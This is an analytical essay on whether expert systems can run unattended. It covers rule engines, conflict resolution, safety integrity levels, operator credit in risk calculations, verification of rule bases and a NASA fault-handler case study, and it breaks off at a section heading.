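# Are Expert Systems Reliable Enough to Run Unattended in Complex Environments?

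## What an expert system is and what running unattended means

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying an inference procedure to explicitly stored expert knowledge. Most of that knowledge consists of if-then rules, which programmers write after long interviews with experts. Laboratories built the early systems in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1980s companies began using them for jobs such as finding machine faults and interpreting measurements from oil wells. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, argued that the word "expert" should suggest narrowness as well as competence, since a system often does well because its subject is so narrow.

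Two early systems made the field well known. Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built MYCIN in the mid-1970s. It asked a doctor questions about a patient, inferred which infection the patient probably had and recommended drugs. *Expert Systems*, Buchanan's survey of what the technology could offer NASA's planned space station, reports that MYCIN's conclusions were as good as those of Stanford's infectious disease specialists. The other system, XCON, checked customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and drew the layout of the 90 or so components. It grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500 by 1986, which took more than 50 person-years of work, and by then it configured over 97 percent of orders for one family of machines. That figure is the share of orders XCON handled, not the share it configured correctly. Digital nearly cancelled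 the project three times while the prototype kept making mistakes.

In both cases people handled the program's output before it took effect. Doctors read MYCIN's advice, and Digital's technical editors used XCON as a tool. If an order was wrong, the customer had to wait for a part. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from the boom years of 1985 and 1986, reports several hundred systems in industrial use and describes them as offering advice. The successes that made expert systems famous therefore provide rather little evidence about how they perform unattended.

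### The parts, and four rules at work

An expert system has three parts. The rule base is a set of if-then rules. The working facts are what the system currently treats as true about the case, drawn from sensors, a user or its own earlier conclusions. The inference engine is the program that determines which rules apply to those facts and in what order they fire, or take effect. Buchanan calls the separation of specialised knowledge from general inference methods the field's main organising principle. It lets someone add or change a rule without rewriting the engine. Bobrow and colleagues say Digital's three earlier attempts to automate its orders with conventional programming failed partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of such a program interacted.

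Take an invented controller for a boiler room, with four rules:

1. IF the gas reading is high AND the pipe pressure is falling, THEN there is a leak.
2. IF there is a leak AND the fans have no order yet, THEN switch the fans on.
3. IF there is a leak AND the fan motor can spark AND the fans have no order yet, THEN hold the fans off.
4. IF there is a leak AND the fans are on hold, THEN open the roof vents.

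Suppose the working facts are a high gas reading, falling pressure, a fan motor that can spark and no order yet for the fans. The engine compares these facts with every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so it fires and adds a new fact, "there is a leak". On the next pass, rules 2 and 3 both match, but rule 2 turns the fans on to clear the gas, while rule 3 keeps them off to avoid igniting it. Whichever fires first replaces "no order yet" with an order, so the other no longer matches. If rule 2 fires first, the motor starts and could ignite the gas. If rule 3 fires first, the fans stay off, rule 4 matches on the next pass and the vents open. Nothing new matches after that, so the engine stops.

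Working from facts towards conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. The engine chooses between rules 2 and 3, a step called conflict resolution. CLIPS, a rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center, lets the programmer give each rule a priority, or "salience". For rules of equal priority it offers seven modes of conflict resolution, one of them random, and the *CLIPS User's Guide* says that no mode is clearly best without considering the application. The default puts newly matched rules ahead of older ones, which does not help here because the same new fact made both rules match at once. The "complexity" mode favours the rule with more conditions, so the fans stay off, and "simplicity" does the reverse. Unless the programmer has given rule 3 a higher priority, whether the room might explode depends on a setting that appears nowhere in the four rules.

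A second problem, which no setting can fix, is that none of the four rules shuts off the gas. An engineer at the panel would do that without thinking. Buchanan notes that when a program works by consulting a person, the person can supply common-sense knowledge, so the program need not contain all of it. If the program runs unattended, someone must have written that knowledge down beforehand.

The rules are also only mostly true. Buchanan contrasts algorithms, which guarantee a right answer if the computer follows the steps, with heuristics, the rules of thumb that experts use where no guaranteed method exists. Because an expert system relies on heuristics, it can apply each rule exactly as written and still be wrong about a patient or a pipe. Checking it for bugs therefore gives less assurance of a right answer than checking a program that sorts a staff list.

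### Other ways of storing expertise

If-then rules like those in the boiler-room example are the most common kind, and their conditions are either true or false. A fuzzy rule allows conditions that are partly true, such as "the room is fairly hot". A room at 27 °C might count as "hot" to degree 0.6 and "warm" to degree 0.4. If the rules set the fan to full speed for hot and half speed for warm, one common method blends them as 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80 percent of full speed. The action changes smoothly with the reading, which suits control work, but the degrees of truth still depend on someone's judgement.

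Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a device works. SOPHIE, an early research system, predicted what a device should do with given inputs, compared the prediction with the device's actual behavior, and used the description to find which parts could be broken. MYCIN had rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease produces a symptom. Reasoning from a model can find faults that no expert thought to list, though in 1986 Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for anything but research.

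Probabilistic networks store how likely each cause is and how strongly it is associated with each sign, and they update the probabilities as findings come in. Hybrids combine rules with machine learning. For example, a trained network might turn a camera image into the fact "there is a person in the room", which ordinary rules then act on. Errors can come from either part, and even a correct rule will act on a false fact.

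### The disputed line with ordinary software

Many programs contain expertise, and Bobrow and colleagues found the boundary between expert systems and other programs "imprecise". Their test was whether a program has an explicit knowledge base and some flexibility in using it. An autopilot performs at a high level but has no explicit store of knowledge. A payroll program contains a good deal of tax law, but in its usual form it can only calculate pay. If programmers put the tax rules in a separate knowledge base, the program could also use them to answer a hypothetical question, such as how two more deductions would change the tax bill.

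Regulators have also defined these systems for legal purposes, but not very consistently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "logic- and knowledge-based" AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines this as solving problems "by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base" and names expert systems as an example. It puts search, optimisation and Bayesian estimation in a separate statistical class. A later version of the scheme, which Waller presented for the agency in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, drops the statistical class and counts search and optimisation as knowledge-based. Further draft guidance, which EASA published in June 2026, also separates knowledge-based AI from traditional programs in which people write each rule into the code and can trace it, according to the blog summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

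The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explains the EU's AI Act, counts expert systems as AI and gives early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example. It excludes programs that follow fixed human-written rules without logical inference, as well as classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions. But a few pages later it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the phrase. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) had already criticized the text that the Commission released in February 2025, and the criticism looks fair on this point.

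The boiler room example shows that the label is a poor guide to reliability. The controller is probably AI under the Commission's definition if an inference engine runs the four rules, but probably ordinary software if the same rules are written as nested if-statements with the same order of priority. The two versions could behave identically on every input.

But the definition does affect which track records people cite. If "expert system" means only a program with a separate rule base and an inference engine, most of the evidence from the 1980s concerns advice, and there is little record of unattended action. If the term also covers autopilots, plant shutdown logic and benefit calculators, the record is long and in places very good. An enthusiast can use the loose definition to cite the autopilot's record in support of a 3,500-rule diagnostic program that shares almost nothing with it,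 and a sceptic can use the strict one to dismiss every success as "just automation". It seems better to compare each record with the system being judged by how many rules interact, whether they are heuristics or settled calculations, and how varied the situations were. Fixed-logic devices are then useful evidence about simple systems, and weaker evidence the more a system differs from them.

The question is currently relevant to aviation. EASA reported in 2023 that some applicants were moving away from machine learning and towards "a renewed set of knowledge-based AI" because of the industry's high safety standards.

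### From advice to unattended action

The same rule base can run with four levels of human oversight. In the first, the boiler-room program displays "possible leak, keep fans off" and an engineer decides what to do. In the second, it prepares the action and waits for the engineer to press a button. In the third, it acts by itself while the engineer watches, ready to override it. In the fourth, it acts and nobody is watching. A mistake in rule 2 would be an annoyance in the first arrangement but could cause an explosion in the fourth.

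Unattended operation means that the system decides and acts with no person watching who could correct it before harm occurs. This is a much stronger condition than "autonomy" in the legal sense. The Commission considers an expert system to have some independence of action if it takes input from a person and produces a recommendation by itself. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision once something applies it automatically. This can happen without any change to the program. An office that stops reading the recommendations before they take effect has moved from the second arrangement to the fourth.

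A system runs unattended when no person would notice an error in time and have the means to stop it. This does not depend on whether anyone is on site. A pumping station may have no staff for months and still be attended, because an operator in another city follows its readings and can stop the pumps. A hospital pump that adjusts a drug at three in the morning is unattended if no one is looking at the display, even with nurses down the corridor. If gas can ignite a second after the fans start, an engineer who watches the screen all day is still not supervising the decision to start them.

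EASA (2026) set out a similar scale for aviation in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Its levels rise from background information, through assistance and automatic action under human oversight, to "advanced automation" with limited or no human intervention in real time. At that top level, the human may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation", as EASA (2026) put it when releasing the June draft. The blog summary describes the remote version as a person who steps in when the system raises an alert. This halfway case is easy to misjudge, because the person is on call only for faults the system detects. If the system misses a fault, no alert goes out and the operation is fully unattended.

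### What makes an environment complex

*The Organization of Expert Systems*, a tutorial by Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), starts with the simplest design, which needs static, reliable input data and a set of possible solutions small enough to search completely. It then relaxes these assumptions one at a time, and each step requires a more elaborate system. A complex environment is one that breaks several of these assumptions at once. Many variables interact, sensors show only part of the situation, conditions change while the program is reasoning, other people or machines act in the same space, and some important events are rare.

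Interaction makes a system harder to check because each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. The boiler-room controller takes three such facts from outside, which makes eight combinations, few enough to check on a sheet of paper. Twenty facts make about a million combinations, and forty make about a trillion. Partial observation causes trouble even in a tiny system. If the gas sensor fails and shows a normal reading, rule 1 never fires. Change is also a problem, because no rule withdraws the conclusion "there is a leak" once the gas has cleared. Nor do the rules account for other agents, such as a cleaner who switches the fans on at the wall. Bobrow and colleagues warned builders to avoid problems that depend on understanding human intentions or complicated relations in time, at least with the methods of 1986.

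The Commission goes further and asserts that systems built on predefined rules cannot deal with situations as complex as those self-driving cars face, with many kinds of road user and practically infinite situations. It offers no test results for this. A few paragraphs later it credits expert-defined rules with sophisticated reasoning "in structured environments", a more modest claim that fits the 1980s record better. Buchanan likewise said that the working systems of his day operated in closely constrained settings.

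Rare events are a problem for unattended use. Bobrow and colleagues advised against building an expert system for problems that come up once every six months, because builders could not collect enough cases to extract the rules or test them. They thought the technology suited problems that were routine and mundane, "not exotic and rare". XCON's maintainers had a regular supply of orders, and a team that sorted each reported problem by its cause and assigned someone to fix it, whereas a leak controller may run for ten years before its first leak gives maintainers a case to check it against.

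## Stating the job and the failure rate that can be tolerated

A leak controller will have a spotless record until its first leak, whether or not its rules are right, so average performance is a poor guide to such a system. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, made this point to builders of expert systems in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988). He argued that "how badly can it fail?" is often a more important question for deployment than "how well does it work?" He mainly had safety-critical systems in mind, but he applied the point wherever some failures would do harm out of all proportion to the benefits of normal running. MYCIN's good showing against Stanford's specialists is evidence only of how well it worked. Rushby added that even for conventional software, engineers still disputed whether the best methods for showing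 that a program works well are also the best for showing that it cannot go badly wrong.

### Desired and minimum competency

In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, Sally Johnson of NASA's Langley Research Center built this distinction into a plan for developing expert systems for aircraft and spacecraft. Citing Rushby's *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), Johnson divided a system's requirements into two categories. Desired competency requirements state how well the system should perform. Johnson accepted that these may be vague and incomplete, because builders often understand the desired behavior poorly before they have built anything. Minimum competency requirements state what the system must and must not do to stay safe. These have to be precise and comprehensive, and the builders rate each one by whether violating it could cause loss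 of life or property, or only inefficiency or discomfort.

Suppose a rule base runs a water-treatment works. "Dose the chlorine as well as an experienced operator would" is a desired requirement, and two experienced operators might disagree about whether the system had met it. "Never send water to the town with chlorine outside these two limits" is a minimum requirement. A very short program could check it, and the operators don't have to agree on what good dosing is to identify dangerous levels.

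The two categories call for different evidence. For life-critical uses, Johnson wanted mathematical proof that the system meets its minimum requirements, with testing and simulation used mainly to tune performance. She also wrote that no credible method yet existed for validating highly reliable knowledge-based systems. Her concern extended to systems that only give advice, since a pilot in an emergency may have no time to consider how the program reached its conclusion. An advisory system used this way is close to unattended.

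Johnson noted that much of an expert system's intended behavior emerges only during development. This is a good reason to write the minimum requirements first. Builders who write them afterwards can easily describe whatever the rules already do.

### From operating conditions to a target

The assessment starts with the operating conditions, the stated range of situations in which the system is meant to work. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, airliner manufacturers are to cover the full normal range given in the flight manual, as well as abnormal and emergency procedures and outside conditions such as turbulence and lightning. For a knowledge-based control system, Johnson also wanted the specification to state the largest error in each input.

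Engineers then list the hazards. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, describes a common type of workshop for this, called a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). The participants combine each quantity in the plant with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late", and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Engineers also use the method on software logic. In the boiler room, considering "fans on too early" would have exposed the clash between rules 2 and 3, and considering "gas supply not stopped" would have exposed the missing rule. For a water works, engineers can start from the Wisconsin Administrative Code's list of conditions that need alarms, which include flooding of the station, chemical feed above or below the desired range, and loss of power.

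For each hazard, the assessor asks whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can do no further harm, and whether it can reach that state before the harm occurs. A water works can often stop while the town draws on stored water. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically, provided that people restart it. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop, and its nearest safe state may be on a runway an hour away. A correct answer is also a failure if it arrives after the deadline, which can be a particular problem for large rule bases. Johnson warned that adding knowledge can increase search times exponentially, while some aircraft functions have deadlines of a few milliseconds.

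Someone must then set a tolerable frequency of harm. Lundteigen observes that this is hard because it means accepting some deaths, however rare. Offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single type of event that could cause such a loss is often ten times stricter. Meeting a limit may not be enough. A principle that began in Britain requires operators to keep reducing a risk that falls between unacceptable and negligible until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

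The last step is to divide the required reduction among the protections. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed the tank's design limit once in five years, but the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the protections must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single device could do this if it failed no more than 5 times in 10,000 demands. Two devices could share the job, with one failing once in 100 demands and the other once in 20, as long as a fault in one does not affect the other.

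### The published scales

A demand is an occasion when a system must act correctly to prevent harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Lundteigen gives the limits as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Low-demand mode: probability of failure on demand | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
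|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Low-demand mode means fewer than one demand a year on average. Some industries exclude level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it. The level also determines how strict the design, tools and working procedures must be, partly because the failure figures don't cover every kind of failure.

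That limitation matters a great deal for expert systems. Unlike a valve, which may wear out at an unpredictable time, a wrong rule is wrong from the day someone writes it, and it causes a failure whenever the facts that trigger it turn up. Lundteigen calls such faults systematic and notes that reliability calculations cannot always include them. We can still define a rule base's probability of failure on demand as the chance that the rules get the next demand wrong. But this chance depends on the mix of demands, so a figure from one site may not hold at another with the same rules.

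For civil aircraft, the FAA defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. It expects the average probability of such a condition to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. At one in a billion, a machine running continuously would have one such failure about every 114,000 years.

The figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because the resulting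 safety in service has been acceptable, but it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. A rule base that could crash an aircraft by itself would seem to violate that requirement, whatever its calculated failure rate.

### What an operator is worth

Plant engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as one of the plant's protections. They commonly assume that an operator who hears an alarm has a 90 percent chance of preventing the accident, which reduces the risk tenfold. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questioned whether plants do enough to justify that assumption. The instrument has to work, the alarm has to be enabled and sound, and the operator has to know the right response and carry it out. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* adds training, the time available and the effect of alarm floods, when many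 alarms sound together. It also lists four tests for a valid protection, which must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* requires a manual shutdown to fit within the process safety time, which is roughly the time between the first deviation and the accident.

In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an alarm with an operator's response as a low-integrity function if the plant claims it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the whole chain from the sensor to the valve counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet much stricter standards.

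There is a reasonable case for giving this credit. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) notes that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognize a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that an incorrect or delayed response can itself trigger an incident. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on crew errors. Its analysis assumes that the crew will carry out the response if they can recognize the problem and the response does not overload them. A pilot may therefore get full credit where a plant operator gets nine-tenths. Both figures are calculation conventions, and neither measures how well a particular person supervises a particular system overnight.

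The operator must also be separate from the system that needs correcting. HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, reports that the process industry's standard allows an ordinary control system to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten, and that the definition of such a system includes the operator's actions. On that reading, an operator who sees only the rule base's own display may not count as any further reduction in risk.

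### The water works at night

In an invented example, a rule base runs a remote water-treatment works at night. About 20 times a year something goes wrong, such as a pump failure or a surge of dirty river water, and the rule base must respond correctly to keep unsafe water from the town. The owners will tolerate a serious event once in 10,000 years. A separate automatic shut-off closes the outlet if the water is unsafe, but it fails once in 100 demands.

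Let p be the rule base's probability of failure on demand. A serious event requires a demand, a failure of the rule base and a failure of the shut-off, so the expected number of serious events per year is 20 × p × 1/100. Setting this equal to 1/10,000 gives p = 5/10,000, so the rule base may fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands.

If an added operator catches nine failures in ten, the expected number becomes 20 × p × 1/10 × 1/100, and the rule base can be allowed to fail 5 times in 1,000 demands. If the owners later remove the operator, the same rule base must be ten times more reliable.

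The calculation assumes that the protections fail independently, so the shut-off still works 99 times in 100 when the rule base has failed, and the operator's misses are unrelated to both. If the rule base and the shut-off shared a chlorine sensor that gave a false normal reading on one demand in 1,000, that fault alone would cause a serious event about once in 50 years with nobody on duty, even if every rule were perfect. That is 200 times the tolerable frequency. To meet the target, all such shared faults together would have to occur on fewer than 5 in a million demands. The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice and asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fire, maintenance mistakes and errors in the specification.

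The 20 demands also cover only trouble that starts outside the rule base. If the rule base opens the chlorine valve for no reason, it causes the danger, and Lundteigen gives a control system no credit as protection in that case. The engineers would have to count such errors separately, against the same limit of once in 10,000 years.

Twenty demands a year also lies outside IEC 61508's low-demand mode, so the hourly column applies. An assessor who looked up 5 in 10,000 in the low-demand column would wrongly arrive at level 3. In high-demand mode, engineers equate the rate of dangerous failures with the rate of hazardous events, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. The rule base may fail dangerously once in 100 years, because the shut-off stops 99 of every 100 such failures. That is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which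 is level 1. Both levels describe the same required reliability, so it is safer to work with the target itself.

HSL reports that when engineers treat an ordinary control system as the source of the trouble, they may claim a rate no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for it. With an independent operator, the water works can tolerate about 1.1 failures per 100,000 hours, which is just within what engineers may claim for an ordinary system. Without the operator, the rate must be ten times lower, so the owners would have to build and assess the rule base as a safety system.

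### The reliability gap

The reliability gap is the difference between the failure rate a use can tolerate and the failure rate the evidence supports. Suppose tests and records support only the claim that the rule base fails at most once in 100 demands. Unattended operation of the works allows at most 5 failures in 10,000 demands, so the supported rate is 20 times too high. The true rate may be much lower, but showing this would take thousands of demands without a failure.

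The owners can reduce the gap without improving the rules, for example by narrowing the operating conditions. Suppose that 12 of the 20 demands come during storms and that staff take over on stormy nights. With only 8 demands left, the tolerable failure rate rises to 12.5 in 10,000 demands. If most of the known failures involved storms, the evidence may also support a lower failure rate for the remaining demands, say 25 in 10,000.

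Another way is to give the rule base a safe state of its own, such as stopping the pumps whenever the readings conflict or no rule applies. If the evidence shows that nine in ten of its failures would end in such a stop, only one in ten is dangerous. The table gives each gap as a ratio.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures allowed per 10,000 demands | Dangerous failures the evidence supports per 10,000 demands | Gap |
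|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended, as first described | 5 | 100 | 20 times too high |
| With an independent operator | 50 | 100 | 2 times too high |
| Unattended, storms excluded | 12.5 | 25 | 2 times too high |
| Unattended, pumps stop when in doubt | 5 | 10 | 2 times too high |
| Unattended, with both changes | 12.5 | 2.5 | None |

Both changes need their own evidence. Excluding storms helps only if something reliably detects a storm and staff arrive in time. Otherwise, the 12 demands still reach the rule base. Nine safe stops in ten is a generous assumption, because a wrong rule can match plausible readings and fire without any conflict to trigger the stop. The pumps and the separate shut-off also need different sensors and switches, or a single fault could disable both. A rule base that has to bring the works to a safe state is a safety-related system by HSE's definition, so the stopping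 rules need at least as much checking as the dosing rules.

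## Checking the rule base for errors

The boiler-room controller has only four rules, so a reader can easily find the clash between rules 2 and 3, but XCON's 3,500 rules are too many to check by reading. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. For a large rule base, engineers do this with programs that search for suspicious patterns and, in a few cases, with mathematical proof. They can use both methods before the system controls anything, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

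### Four kinds of anomaly

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts these patterns, called anomalies, into four kinds. The definitions require two lists from the experts as well as the rules. One lists the final conclusions the system should reach, such as an order to a valve. The other lists combinations that must not occur, such as orders to start and stop the same pump. The examples below are invented rules for a water-treatment works.

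| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would never change a final conclusion | IF chlorine is high, THEN close the outlet. IF chlorine is high AND the river is muddy, THEN close the outlet. |
| Ambivalence | Some possible inputs lead to conclusions that must not occur together | IF the tank is low, THEN start the pump. IF the motor is hot, THEN stop the pump. |
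| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to where it started | IF the filter is blocked, THEN the flow is low. IF the flow is low, THEN the filter is blocked. |
| Deficiency | Some possible inputs lead to no final conclusion | IF the water is clear, THEN use the low dose. IF the water is very cloudy, THEN use the high dose. (No rule covers slightly cloudy water.) |

An anomaly is a symptom of a possible error. The second chlorine rule does no harm as it stands, but its author may have meant to write "chlorine is low", in which case the rule base lacks a rule it needs. Or someone may later change the first rule and forget the second. Some programmers write overlapping rules on purpose, with a general rule as the fallback for a special case. Preece and colleagues wanted tools to report these as well, because the fallback works only if the engine tries the rules in the order the programmer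 intended.

Circular rules are also harmless in many engines, because those engines do not fire a rule twice on the same facts. But if no sensor or other rule can establish either "the filter is blocked" or "the flow is low", neither of the circular rules can fire, so both are useless.

Redundancy includes rules that can never fire because their conditions cannot all be true at once, and conclusions that nothing uses. Unused conclusions are often typing mistakes. In one of Preece and colleagues' examples, a rule concludes that someone is a "PROFESOR", which matches no condition in the rule base.

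### How a tool finds them

The checks that need the least computation treat the rule base as a network. The tool links one rule to another wherever the first rule's conclusion appears among the second rule's conditions. A loop in the network is a circularity, and a conclusion is a dead end if no rule uses it as a condition and it is not on the list of final conclusions. The time these checks take grows in proportion to the number of rules.

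Other checks compare the rules in pairs. A rule base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 6.1 million for one of XCON's size, which a computer can easily check. Stanford researchers built an early tool for this, the Rule Checker Program, in 1982 for a medical expert system called ONCOCIN. It looked for pairs of rules that give the same item different values and in which one rule's conditions include all of the other's. Rules 2 and 3 in the boiler room fit this pattern, since any facts that satisfy rule 3 also satisfy rule 2.

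Comparing pairs misses conflicts that arise through a chain of rules. Suppose one rule infers a flood from muddy water, a second stops the pump in a flood, and a third starts the pump when the tank is low. KB-Reducer, which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed in 1987, traces each conclusion back to the smallest sets of inputs that produce it. It traces "stop the pump" to muddy water and "start the pump" to a low tank. The water can be muddy while the tank is low, so the tool reports a conflict. On a workstation of the time, it took ten hours to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 of these input sets.

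Deficiency is the hardest anomaly to find because the tool has to look for something absent. The direct method is to try every combination of input values. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about one second for 30 inputs, 36 years for 60 and 37,000 years for 70. Inputs with more than two possible values raise the number further. Preece and colleagues describe a base of only 144 rules that had 49 inputs with three possible values each, which gives 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations.

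Their own tool, COVER, generated only about 11,000 combinations for that rule base because it uses two shortcuts. First, it starts with the smallest combinations, and once it finds a gap, it skips every larger combination that contains the gap. For example, if no rule covers a blocked filter, COVER doesn't try a blocked filter on a hot day. Second, it combines only inputs that existing rules already connect, so it may miss a gap if the builders never realized that two inputs matter together. Modern logic solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but no known method is fast on every rule base.

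More computing power doesn't help with constraints nobody wrote down. Johnson pointed out that a static analysis tool, which examines rules without running them, can find only violations of the constraints people have given it. If nobody declares that starting and stopping a pump are incompatible, the tool won't flag rules that order both.

The tools in the survey also assume that a conclusion, once reached, stays true. This assumption suits a diagnostic program better than a control program, which replaces facts as it runs. Preece and colleagues thought verification techniques could do little for rule bases that mix knowledge with step-by-step procedures in an ad hoc way.

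### A fault handler for NASA's astronauts

Engineers at McDonnell Douglas wrote one such rule base for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the spacecraft. The unit had two control systems, side A and side B, and a backup mode in which one side could work alone. Astronauts had to diagnose faults themselves, which limited how NASA could use the unit, so the engineers built a prototype expert system in CLIPS to do it for them. Rushby and Crow (1990) examined the prototype in detail in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. It was only a demonstration for a simplified version of the unit, and its builders had not tested it exhaustively.

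The program compared the thrusters that were on with those the astronaut's command required. If they differed, it marked one side as suspect, tested both sides in backup mode and chose one that worked. If neither worked, it called for help. The program had 104 rules, and 73 of them only recorded which thrusters belong to which command.

If the astronaut gave no command, the program went into an infinite loop, so it could not detect a thruster firing without a command, which is clearly a fault. If two commands arrived together, which the unit's real electronics accepted, no checking rule applied and the program reported no fault. The program also missed a fault when other settings contradicted each other. In one such test, side A had switched on only one of the two thrusters it needed, but the program reported no fault on either side.

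These false reports all occurred because the program treated a side as healthy whenever none of its fault rules fired. It had no rule that recognized a healthy side, so it could not distinguish a case its rules did not cover from one with nothing wrong. An astronaut watching the thrusters might notice the difference, but an unattended program would continue.

Rushby and Crow then found they could not explain why the program worked as well as it did. After it marked a side as suspect, two kinds of rules matched at the same time. One kind tested the side's backup mode and the other declared the backup good. The program gave the right answer only if the testing rules fired first, but nothing in the rules ensured that order. The version of CLIPS in use happened to favor rules that came earlier in the file, and the testing rules came earlier. The CLIPS documentation warned programmers not to rely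 on any order in such cases.

To confirm this, Rushby and Crow ran the program with a fault in both modes of side A. With the rules in their original order, the program marked side A as suspect, tested it and found it bad. They then moved the recovery rules ahead of the testing rules without changing the wording of any rule. The program again marked side A as suspect, but declared it good without testing it. Rushby and Crow called it a "dangerous delusion" to think that people can understand a rule base without knowing how the engine runs it.

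Simple text searches, a reading of the code and a tool supplied with CLIPS revealed several smaller mistakes. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster" instead of "checking thrusters". Two rules had the same name. Four rules for the gyroscope required the automatic attitude hold to be off, while all similar rules required it to be on. The program also recorded four facts that no rule used.

For the main tests, Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into 11 classes, each made up of inputs that the program should treat alike. They ran thousands of generated cases on seven classes and a few cases on each of the others. The program failed on four classes. Two were the classes with no command and with several commands. In the other two, it reported that both sides had failed before it had checked the second one, although it then recovered correctly.

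Rushby and Crow also rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language. About 100 lines of BASIC, which a reviewer can check in an afternoon, replaced 97 rules that had taken up 1,467 lines. The new version also rejected missing and multiple commands with an error message. The comparison favors BASIC somewhat, because Rushby and Crow already knew the problem thoroughly and did not test every path through the new version.

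The ease of the rewrite supported Rushby and Crow's view that the prototype was hardly an expert system. It did no heuristic search but looked up the right answer in a table and followed a fixed procedure, and they called it "just a program" written in an expert-system language. The study is therefore better evidence about rule languages than about heuristic knowledge. They conceded that the task suited rules badly, but thought their doubts applied to other CLIPS programs too. A fault handler for the real unit would need far more functions, and they did not believe any technique known in 1990 could assure the reliability of a CLIPS program that complex.

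That judgment seems sound for procedures written as rules. It less clearly applies to a diagnostic rule base in which the order of firing doesn't matter. But builders have to show that the order doesn't matter, and running the program may not reveal a case where it does. The engineers at McDonnell Douglas apparently assumed that earlier rules fire first, although the CLIPS documentation warned against relying on this. Rushby and Crow noted that experience with that version of CLIPS did not contradict the assumption.

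### Sensitivity to order, inputs and constants

Johnson wanted developers to look for three sensitivities, one of which is sensitivity to the order in which rules fire. Developers can test for this directly by running each case many times with the order of equally ranked rules shuffled. Rushby and Crow asked for a mode in CLIPS that would do this, and CLIPS later added a random setting that makes the test possible.

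A small change in an input can also cause a large change in the output. Suppose the water works doubles its chlorine dose when a reading falls below 0.50 and otherwise keeps the dose the same. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.02, a true value of 0.51 may produce either action. Developers can find such points by shifting each input by the size of its likely error and rerunning the case.

Third, the system is sensitive to constants in its rules, such as thresholds and certainty factors. A certainty factor is a number that expresses how strongly a sign supports a conclusion. Suppose two signs of contamination have certainty factors of 0.60 and 0.50. A common formula combines them as 0.60 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.80. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would then close the outlet. If the expert had said 0.58 instead of 0.60, a difference few experts could defend, the total would be 0.79 and the outlet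 would stay open.

Johnson did not regard sensitivity as proof of an error. A shut-off has to act at some threshold, so readings just either side of it will always be treated differently. The test identifies the numbers that must be accurate, so experts should review those first.

### Proving that a rule base is safe

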